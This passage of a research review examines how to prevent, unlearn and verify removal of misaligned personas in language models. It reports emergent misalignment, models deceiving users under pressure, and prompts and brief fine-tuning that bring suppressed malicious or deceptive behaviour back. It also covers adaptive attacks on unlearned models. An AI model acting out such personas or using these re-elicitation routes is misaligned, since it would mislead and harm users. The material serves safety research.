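where $\hat v$ is the direction with length one. The researchers stop doing this after training. In the toy calculation, the position along the direction is now always zero, whatever $w$ is, so changing $w$ can't lower the loss and the weights have no reason to move that way. The model must find some other way to fit the data.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Casademunt and colleagues used interpretability tools to find their directions in the model's activations. Drake and Eberstadt instead used a single direction, the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers, which also helped.

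The table compares these methods. The two sets of rows from Grant and colleagues use the evil score, and the others use the percentage of misaligned answers, so the sizes of the reductions can't be compared across studies.

| Study and training data | Method | Without it | With it | Effect on what the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues, very evil answers | Preventative steering | 91.7 | 33.3 | Capitals fell from 99.4% to 50.8% |
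| | Inoculation, three prompts | 91.7 | 31.6 | Capitals fell from 99.4% to 54.8% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code | Inoculation | 4.75% | 0.0% | Insecure code fell from 27.8% to 9.7% |
| | Blocking one direction | 4.75% | 1.6% | Insecure code 8.0%, against 10.4% when blocking a random direction |
| Nadaf, bad advice | Blocking a set of directions | 27.7% | 0.0% | The model no longer learned to give the bad advice |

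Nadaf's result shows the main difficulty with blocking a persona. A model can write insecure code without being malicious, so it can still learn to write that code when the malicious persona is blocked. But giving reckless advice may be part of being a reckless adviser, so blocking that persona may also stop the model from learning to give the advice. A developer might welcome this if the data contains nothing useful, but not if it mixes good and bad lessons.

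Nadaf also blocked weight changes along directions that misaligned models share. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but greatly reduced its ability to depict a capable bad character on request. A random restriction of the same size did not harm that ability. Blocking an antagonist persona may therefore also make a model worse at fiction.

*BLOCK-EM* penalises changes in selected features instead of deleting them. Restricting both the features that rise with misalignment and those that fall worked better than restricting either kind alone. At the best setting, with 42 features, misalignment fell by 95% and performance on the narrow task improved. But longer training on the bad data bypassed the restriction.

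### When does fine-tuning strengthen the persona?

Drake and Eberstadt investigated why the same data strengthens a misaligned persona in some training runs and not in others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B in two ways on the 6,000 examples of insecure code. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank training (LoRA) leaves those weights fixed and trains a small add-on, which needs far fewer computing resources. After low-rank training, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Low-rank training also moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

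The proposed explanation is that a small add-on has little room to build a specialised way of writing insecure code, so training takes the easier route of strengthening a character the model already has that would write it. Full fine-tuning has enough room to build the specialised method. In support of this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest add-on to 1.3% with the largest, even though the model with the largest add-on wrote insecure code more often.

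They also found that moving the model towards the persona reduced its training loss on insecure code before fine-tuning, and made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. But moving towards the persona also reduced the loss about 70% as much on secure code, so much of the benefit has little to do with the code being insecure.

Full fine-tuning can still misalign a model. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model misaligned about 22% of the time, and full fine-tuning on insecure code had already misaligned GPT-4o. The effect of the add-on's size also did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The explanation seems plausible for one model and one kind of data, but a developer can't assume it holds for others.

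### Why does steering away backfire?

In their most informative experiment, Drake and Eberstadt reversed preventative steering by steering Qwen2.5-7B away from the misaligned persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Once the steering stopped, the model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time on average over three training runs, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training. In one run, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% with weaker steering and to 51.2% with stronger steering.

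Drake and Eberstadt's interpretation matches the toy calculation. They call the effect the mirror image of preventative steering, because subtracting the direction leaves training a larger gap to close and the weights overcompensate. Misalignment increased with steering strength, and random directions did not produce this increase, which supports their explanation. However, the explanation doesn't account for why random directions reduced misalignment, to between 15.5% and 19.4%.

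They also conclude that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. That goes further than their experiment supports, because steering away from the direction lets the weights compensate, whereas blocking it removes any compensation. Nadaf points out this difference and found in an experiment that blocking entirely stopped misalignment from openly bad advice. The two studies used different model sizes and kinds of fine-tuning, so testing both methods on the same model would be more conclusive.

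Steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering in a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt take this as evidence that steering along a direction cannot install the persona. But this result is expected if preventative steering works as its inventors say, because adding the direction during training should make the weights less likely to learn the persona. Insecure code also made the 7-billion-parameter model only slightly misaligned, so any effect of steering would have been hard to detect.

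### Effects on other traits

A persona vector can change more than the trait it is named after. Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector, at high strength, also protected a model against learning sycophancy, reducing its sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil, and the evil score remained at 81.4. Measurements on the untrained model had predicted this asymmetry, so developers may be able to anticipate some of these effects.

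Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering affects refusal by fine-tuning three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering at various strengths. Steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. But the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time, so the vector affected refusal much more than hallucination.

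This may be because steering prevented much of the damage that the hallucination data did to the models' refusals. On Llama, for example, 61% of harmful requests succeeded after training on that data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data.

Some side effects were unwanted. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. On the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with another set of unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Coherence and MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small changes could be noise, but the large ones appeared in all three models.

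### Prompts that bring the antagonist back

A more serious weakness of inoculation prompting is that misaligned behavior can return when the training prompt is used again. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. Afterwards, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

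That prompt is an open instruction to be malicious, but harmless prompts can also bring back misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could do so in a model inoculated while learning insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same effect when GPT-4.1 was prompted to be truth-seeking or honest. Those prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

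The same paper describes training GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of the training data. The researchers then tried inoculation, training the model under a prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, this largely prevented the behaviour when there was no system prompt. But when the training prompt was used again, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. It sometimes did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

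Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would have this effect. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered and compared them with the average during inoculated training. The more similar the activations were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave a correlation of only 0.67. In a second experiment, where inoculation had suppressed writing in capitals, only the similarity of activations predicted which prompts would bring the capitals back. These are correlations, but they suggest that the antagonist persona returns when a prompt recreates the internal state the model was in when it learned that persona.

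Training a model on answers it wrote itself can reduce the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was inoculated while learning to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the training prompt, it was misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself. With self-written answers, harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. This method did not work equally well for every model. Moving inoculation to midtraining doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that marks unsafe text with an invented word. Every tested prompt containing the word made the model more misaligned, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too.

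Preventative steering probably has a similar weakness, since the model learns to produce the bad answers while the vector is present. In the toy calculation, adding the same amount of steering after training brings the position back to $t$, where the model fits the bad data best. An ordinary user can't add a vector to the activations, but prompts also move activations, and a prompt that asks for a villain might move them in much the same direction. Still, the vector does more than serve as a cue, because when Grant and colleagues replaced it with a random vector of the same length, the model became almost as evil as it did without protection.

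### The direction has to exist first

Researchers can make a persona vector only if the model's activations differ between an evil speaker and a good one, and the vector is useful only if adding it changes behaviour in the expected way. Preventative steering therefore works with a persona, or at least parts of one, that the model already has. It can keep fine-tuning from strengthening that persona, but its success is not evidence that the persona is gone.

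A model can also have such a direction even if steering along it doesn't produce the persona. Drake and Eberstadt found that activations in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B distinguished misaligned from aligned answers, but steering the base model along the persona direction mostly made it incoherent. When they added the direction to another model that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that a model that doesn't act as a villain when steered may still contain representations that later training could use.

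The protection also depends on whoever trains the model choosing to use it. A developer can add the vector or the inoculation prompt while fine-tuning on data that might be bad. Someone who downloads the finished model and wants to fine-tune it into a dishonest financial adviser can leave them out.

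## Can a character-level disposition be unlearned?

Unlearning can make a persona very hard to bring out with a prompt, but nobody has shown that it removes the persona. The researchers who unlearned whole personas did not test whether retraining would bring them back. When other researchers unlearned a related disposition, lying to please the user, ten training examples brought most of it back.

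### Forgetting a fact and forgetting a way of answering

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Most unlearning work targets content, such as the text of a novel or the methods for growing a dangerous virus. The developer collects examples of that content, called the forget set, and trains the model to stop reproducing them. The developer also trains the model on other text, called the retain set, to preserve the rest of what it knows. Success is fairly easy to define, because a question about the virus has a correct answer that the model should no longer give.

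Unlearning a persona means removing the link between a situation and a way of responding to it. Removing a particular answer would not be enough, because the ruinous financial adviser can recommend a worthless scheme or a crippling loan, and can give equally damaging advice about a marriage. The model also needs to keep the facts he relies on, since an honest adviser has to know how frauds work. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, describe their aim as unlearning when a model deceives rather than what it knows. In one of their examples, a model knows that Concorde was assembled in Filton but endorses a user's wrong guess when the system prompt tells it to please the user. After unlearning, the model should no longer endorse the guess but should still know where Concorde was assembled.

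Relearning is also harder to interpret for a persona than for facts. Suppose a model has unlearned fifty unrelated facts and someone retrains it on half of them. If the other half come back too, they must still have been in the weights, because the model couldn't have worked them out from the first half. But ten cruel answers might teach a model cruelty in general, so we can't conclude that a persona that comes back was still in the weights without comparing the model to one that never had the persona.

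### What happened when researchers unlearned facts

Early unlearning methods mostly hid facts instead of removing them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested several, including gradient ascent (training in reverse on the unwanted text) and training on false versions of the facts. Their attacks on the treated models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

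Two studies in 2025 had more success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, after deleting every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods could withstand.

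Filtering may not work as well against personas. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. In some tests, fine-tuning corrupted these models about as easily as unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that their filtered model became malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice.

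The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A system prompt that describes a villain may have a similar effect, because it supplies the character the filter was meant to keep out. The data needed to restore a persona is also cheaper. Anyone can write a few dozen spiteful replies, whereas the collection of hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests that included the biology text cost over $200,000 to make.

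Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation, which trains one network to copy the output probabilities of another, called the teacher. Their first experiment comes close to testing the fourth standard of removal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. So a model can behave almost identically to one that never learned an ability and still have most of that ability in its weights.

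A developer doesn't normally have a perfect teacher, but an imperfect one worked too. The researchers suppressed an ability with an ordinary unlearning method and distilled the result into a fresh network, which made the ability much harder to relearn. To save computing power, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

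where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is lost. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. The results were less impressive on a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B and hazardous knowledge. There it cost nearly five points of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for the distillation.

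"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" tests distillation on Korean, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not on personas. A persona would probably be harder to remove, because the student model learns whatever the teacher's predictions reveal. If the teacher can still predict what a swindler in a novel will say next, the student will learn to predict it too. Distillation could remove the swindler only if the teacher had become bad at predicting him, or if the distillation text contained nobody like him.

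### Why suppressing answers is not enough

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to personas directly. Their benchmark, PersonaUnlearnBench, covers six models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. The evil and impolite personas are the clearest antagonists, since they show malice and contempt. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as a humane assistant for the evil one.

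Each model answers the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be humane. A judge model discards any pair in which either answer is out of character or unusable. Training uses 400 of the remaining pairs, with the evil answers as the forget set and the humane ones as the retain set. The test combines 50 new questions with five newly worded pairs of instructions, giving 250 contexts for each persona.

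Four scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

- Forgetting measures how little the persona appears when the instructions ask for it. The judge rates each answer from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (dominated by it), and an average rating of $\bar L$ gives a score of $25(4-\bar L)$.
- Counterpart preservation measures how well the model plays the desirable counterpart on request.
- Response quality measures whether answers are coherent, relevant and complete.
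- General utility is the average of four standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions.

A small experiment on the impolite persona in Llama 3.1 8B shows why unlearning methods designed for facts can fail. One of them, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. It greatly reduced the model's ability to reproduce its old rude answers, with extraction strength (how much of the end of an answer the model can still predict correctly) falling from 0.219 to 0.042. But forgetting rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, because the model was now rude in other ways.

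Gradient ascent and a method that scrambles the model's activations had much higher forgetting scores, but both broke the model instead of removing the persona. Gradient ascent scored 73.7 for forgetting and 1.1 for response quality. Only 19 of its 250 answers were intelligible to the judge, and the forgetting score was the average over those 19. The scrambling method's forgetting score of 75.0 was based on three readable answers.

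The experiment used only 30 training updates, which understates how well the older methods work. They can suppress a persona, but not reliably. In the main comparison, with 75 updates and tuned settings, NPO nearly eliminated the sycophantic and apathetic personas in the same model, and response quality improved. It still failed on hallucination (a forgetting score of 8.8) and on the impolite persona in Qwen3.5-9B (1.4). Gradient ascent with gentler settings kept Llama's answers readable but left the model as impolite as before.

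### How PACE works

Li and colleagues propose Persona Contrastive Erasure (PACE), which trains the model so that a prompt asking for a villain produces nearly the same activations as a prompt asking for the villain's counterpart would.

They first find a persona direction by comparing answers to the same questions in the two characters. To choose a layer, they take the six where the direction best separates the two kinds of prompt, then steer against the persona at each one to see which affects behaviour. The steering test is needed because a direction can identify a persona without controlling it. In Gemma 4 12B, one layer separated hallucinating from honest prompts perfectly, yet steering there reduced hallucination by only 1.5 points out of 100.

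Training then works on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For question $i$, let $h_i^{\text{t}}$ be the activation under the target prompt (the one that asks for the villain) and $h_i^{\text{c}}$ the original model's activation under the counterpart prompt. Their positions along the persona direction $\hat v$ are $s_i^{\text{t}}$ and $s_i^{\text{c}}$. The erase loss is

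$$\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;s_i^{\text{t}}-s_i^{\text{c}}+m\right)$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose the prompt for the ruinous adviser puts the model at 9 along the direction, the prompt for a humane adviser puts it at 2, and the margin is 1. The loss is then 8, and it reaches zero once the ruinous prompt puts the model at 1 or below. After that there is nothing to gain from pushing further, which limits the damage.

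The erase loss doesn't control the rest of the activation, so the model could satisfy it by entering a state that produces nonsense. The anchor loss deals with this. It removes the persona direction from both activations and penalises any difference in where the remainders point:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\cos\left(Ph_i^{\text{t}},\,Ph_i^{\text{c}}\right)\right],\qquad P=I-\hat v\hat v^{\top}$$

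Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the anchor loss. Both terms seem necessary. For the sycophantic persona in Gemma 4 12B, forgetting reached 18.3 with the erase loss alone, 14.9 with the anchor loss alone and 59.2 with both.

Both losses depend only on activations at the chosen layer, so they produce no gradient for the later layers. For the evil persona in Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer is the 16th of 32. PACE changes how the first half of the network responds to a villainous prompt, but the second half would presumably still turn a villainous internal state into villainous text if something else produced that state. A simple test would be to steer the edited model along the persona direction above the chosen layer. If the persona returned, PACE would have blocked one route to it but left the later layers able to express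 it.

### What PACE achieved and what it cost

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose general utility was 68.7 before the edit.

| Persona | Forgetting before | Forgetting after | Response quality | General utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 63.8 |
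| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 64.3 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 63.7 → 82.3 | 66.1 |

In one test question, a user described a friend who owed them $2,000 and kept avoiding repayment. When instructed to ruin the user's life, the original model expressed enthusiasm for creating chaos and recommended an aggressive plan. The edited model, given the same instructions, suggested a calm and honest conversation.

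PACE had the highest forgetting score for each of the four personas other than evil in all three smaller models. Its lowest scores were 75.5 for hallucination in Gemma 4 12B, 77.9 for sycophancy in Gemma, and 79.6 for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-9B. Even those scores may be too high. In one case, an edited Gemma model told a user that a risky mortgage plan was correct and well reasoned, but the answer as a whole still scored 75 for forgetting.

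The results for the evil persona are harder to interpret because some models already refused to play it. Qwen3.5-9B had a forgetting score of 83.4 before any edit, 97.6 after PACE, and 100 after NPO. The Gemma 4 12B result is more informative because its score rose from 26.9 to 97.8.

On the three larger models, Li and colleagues trained small add-ons instead of all the weights. Forgetting was at least 98.9 for every persona in Qwen3.8-27B and at least 86.1 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma 4 31B it ranged from 52.8 for sycophancy to 100 for the apathetic and evil personas.

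Unlearning a persona usually lowered general utility by a few points, but some losses were larger. Unlearning the impolite persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on following instructions by 10.5 points and Gemma 4 12B's score on general knowledge by 13.9 points. In Qwen3.8-27B, unlearning apathy reduced average utility from 70.0 to 58.9. These are large losses for making a model polite or attentive, though a developer might accept them to get rid of a malicious persona.

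None of the four scores measures whether the edited model can still write a villain for a novelist, explain one to a regulator or play an unrelated character. Li and colleagues intend the edited model to still be able to play other characters, but the counterpart score tests only the one desirable character that the training protected.

### Harder prompts

The researchers then tried harder to bring back the personas in the edited Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions per persona. Another language model wrote text around each question, read the reply and tried again, making five attempts in all. The score was based on the reply that showed the persona most strongly.

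Forgetting fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. It stayed at 100.0 for the impolite persona, 99.0 for the apathetic one and 91.5 for the evil one. The score of 91.5 could mean that the answers to 17 of the 50 questions showed a faint trace of evil, or that four answers were dominated by it and one showed a trace. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, although four users in fifty receiving ruinous advice would be much worse than seventeen receiving a slightly cold remark.

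This attack was also fairly mild. The attacker could add at most 200 tokens, could not change the system prompt or write the start of the reply, and never saw the judge's scores. Someone running a downloaded model would face none of these limits.

The personas stayed absent more consistently when the researchers changed the test conditions without adapting to the model's replies. Over five-turn conversations, forgetting never fell below 94.5 for sycophancy, 86.5 for hallucination or 98.0 for the others. For the impolite persona, it stayed at 100 when they translated the prompts into Chinese, French, Spanish and German. They also wrote new questions and instructions, not used in training or to choose settings. Forgetting on these was at least 95.0 for all five personas, so PACE's effect is evidently not limited to the wording of its training prompts.

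Li and colleagues trained each model only once and left durability after further fine-tuning to future work. PACE therefore meets at most the second standard, inaccessibility, and only for the prompts they tried. It does not meet that standard for sycophancy and hallucination, because five attempts were enough to find prompts that partly worked.

### Does an unlearned disposition come back?

Tang and Khanna ran the missing test on deception, which is narrower than a persona but also depends on context. They used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For most of their examples, they asked a factual question by itself, then asked it again with a false suggestion from the user and a system prompt that made agreement the goal. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly the first time but endorsed the falsehood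 the second time. A smaller set used system prompts that gave the model other reasons to lie.

Training QwQ to answer under pressure exactly as it did without pressure cut its deception from 66.6% to 0.7%, but also made it largely ignore its system prompt. It kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, such as a planned surprise, compared with 27 before. Its compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. General tests of knowledge and mathematics didn't reveal the problem, because their questions came without system prompts.

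PACE could have a similar side effect, since it trains the model to respond to a hostile system prompt as if the prompt had been kind. The model's decline in instruction following might be a sign of this, but general damage to the model could also explain it. Testing whether an edited model still follows harmless system prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

Tang and Khanna largely solved the problem for deception. In their version, the model's reasoning acknowledges the pressure, decides not to give in, and continues to the honest answer. They also mixed in examples of harmless system prompts that the model should obey. Deception fell to 1.0% in QwQ and 2.5% in the other model, and both kept nearly as many secrets as before.

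They then trained each treated model for ten steps, using one deceptive answer per step. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions on which the model endorsed the falsehood, according to an automatic check.

| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After ten steps on examples it had unlearned | After ten steps on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 2.9 | 59.3 | 71.8 |
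| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | 63.1 | 6.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

Training on ten new examples was enough to bring the treated models' rate of lying back to its original level or higher. The same training made the untreated QwQ lie on 44% of the questions on which it had not lied before, and the other untreated model on 31%. The treated models therefore seem to have been recovering a disposition more than learning one. The comparison is imperfect because the untreated models already lied often, and the questions on which they had stayed honest may have been those where they were hardest to sway.

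Training on honest answers to related questions undid much less of the unlearning. After 100 steps, models treated with the simpler remedy still lied only 2.2% and 5.8% of the time. The unlearning was therefore durable under this kind of training, but not under a deliberate attempt to undo it.

Measurements of the models' activations suggest why. The treated models still detected the pressure to lie, but a shift in the late layers cancelled its effect, and a few steps of training could undo that shift. PACE edits the network up to a chosen layer and might fail in a different way, but it also leaves much of the network unchanged.

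Simulating the attack during unlearning made the simpler remedy more durable. After training on ten deceptive examples of the kind the models had unlearned, the rate was 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the other model. But 25 examples defeated the protection in QwQ, and tripling the attacker's learning rate defeated it in both models. The models also responded even less to their instructions than before.

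### Can an edit be harder to undo?

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that unlearning is easy to reverse because it usually changes the directions that an attacker's training will change back. The model's activations on the unwanted text vary most along these directions, which mostly represent what that text has in common with harmless text. In one biology test, the 50 directions with the most variation accounted for 33% to 41% of the weight changes that standard unlearning methods made within the directions examined, and 34% of those made by the attacker's fine-tuning.

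RepSelect reduces changes along these directions before it edits the weights. If $a$ is an activation, $v_i$ one of the $k$ most prominent directions and $\lambda_i$ its strength, the method uses

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component, while the weakest is unchanged. With this filter, only about 6% of the weight changes fell in the top 50 directions.

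The researchers tested the edit on three models, using three factual datasets and two tendencies, sycophancy and encouraging the abuse of animals. For the tendencies, it helped to bring out the behaviour first. The researchers trained a temporary add-on to do this, calculated the edit with the add-on in place and then discarded it. Without this step, the edit lost between 14% and 66% of its effect on the tendencies and on one of the factual datasets. The researchers think this is because the models largely suppress these tendencies by default, so the edit can target them accurately only after they are brought out.

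After ten rounds of retraining on unwanted examples, the reduction that survived was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five older methods. This is the best evidence that unlearning a disposition can be less shallow than it was in Tang and Khanna's experiments. But the older methods had left almost no lasting reduction, so one many times larger can still be small. In Llama 3.1 8B, retraining raised the average token probability in the abusive answers from 0.128 to 0.178, and the lasting reduction on such material was about 13%. On the biology facts, the average token probability rose only from 0.017 to 0.033.

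Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token compounds, so a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But a model can express the same tendency in many other answers. NPO also made Llama's old insults harder to reproduce, yet the model kept insulting people in new words. A second check by Sondej and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it compared the wording of freely written answers with that of the unwanted ones. Having a judge rate the retrained models' new answers for cruelty or flattery would better show how much of the disposition had returned.

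## How could removal be verified when any context might bring the persona back?

No existing test can verify that an antagonist persona will stay away in every context, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. If the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues is right, a few hundred well-chosen tokens may be enough to bring back a suppressed antagonist, but testers don't know which ones.

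Developers can still gather evidence of removal, but its strength varies greatly by method. Ordinary testing provides the weakest evidence. The test closest to the definition of removal trains the persona into a treated model and a model that never had it, then compares how quickly each learns it.

### How much do clean test results prove?

Suppose testers draw 3,000 conversations at random from some collection, and the ruinous financial adviser never appears. If he appears at a true rate of $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

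$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

If a model gives no ruinous answers in about 3,000 randomly sampled test conversations, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of such answers is no higher than about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 10 million conversations would still include about 10,000 ruinous answers. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take about 30 million tests with no ruinous answers.

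The bound also applies only to the collection the test prompts came from. GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code seemed almost free of misalignment until a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings. More tests without that system prompt would not have revealed the problem.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is often doubtful. In the main test by Li and colleagues, the 250 contexts for each persona combine 50 questions with five wordings of the instructions. If all 250 were independent and the persona appeared in none of them, the failure rate would be at most 1.2%. But if the persona's appearance depends mainly on the wording, there are effectively only five trials, and the persona could still appear under up to 45% of wordings. Even independent tests can't show that the persona is inaccessible, because sampling can put an upper bound on the share of prompts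 that bring it out but can't show that the share is zero.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling. When a behaviour's probability is well below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ outputs almost always contains no cases of it, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

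Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution $q$ in which the bad behaviour is more common than in the ordinary distribution $p$, then weights the results to correct for this:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{bad}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{bad}]\right]$$

For example, suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about fishing, and the model gives ruinous advice in a tenth of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a test of 3,000 random conversations would almost certainly find no failures. A tester who samples 1,000 fishing conversations would find about 100, and could divide that 10% rate by 100,000 to get the correct overall rate. But the tester has to know to sample fishing conversations. Wu and Hilton's methods search automatically for inputs that reveal failures, but they also fail if the search finds none.

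Activation extrapolation records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the bad output, so it doesn't need an input that triggers that output. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

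Wu and Hilton tested these methods on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token, using tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens, input search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. This error is dangerous in a safety test because a tester could take the zero as evidence that the model is safe.

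Parulekar and Liu's method works in stages. It finds activations that go partway towards the rare output, looks among similar activations for ones that go further, and multiplies together the proportions kept at each stage. Nine stages that each keep a tenth would reach one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates counted for more.

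These experiments are far from a test for an antagonist persona, because the models were tiny and a persona appears over whole answers rather than in a single token.

#### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-sized assistants, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that looks harmless after one try might produce a bad answer once in 10,000 tries. They mostly calculated this chance from the probabilities the model assigned to a specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers.

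The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. For large $n$, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds should rise roughly linearly with $\log n$. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the score is −3 for the worst prompt in 100 and −2.5 for the worst in 1,000. Extending the line gives the last two rows of this table.

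| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one gets ruinous advice |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 530 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 195,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 88 |

Testing each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly reveal no bad behavior, yet the trend predicts that 100,000 prompts would include one that elicits it more than 1% of the time.

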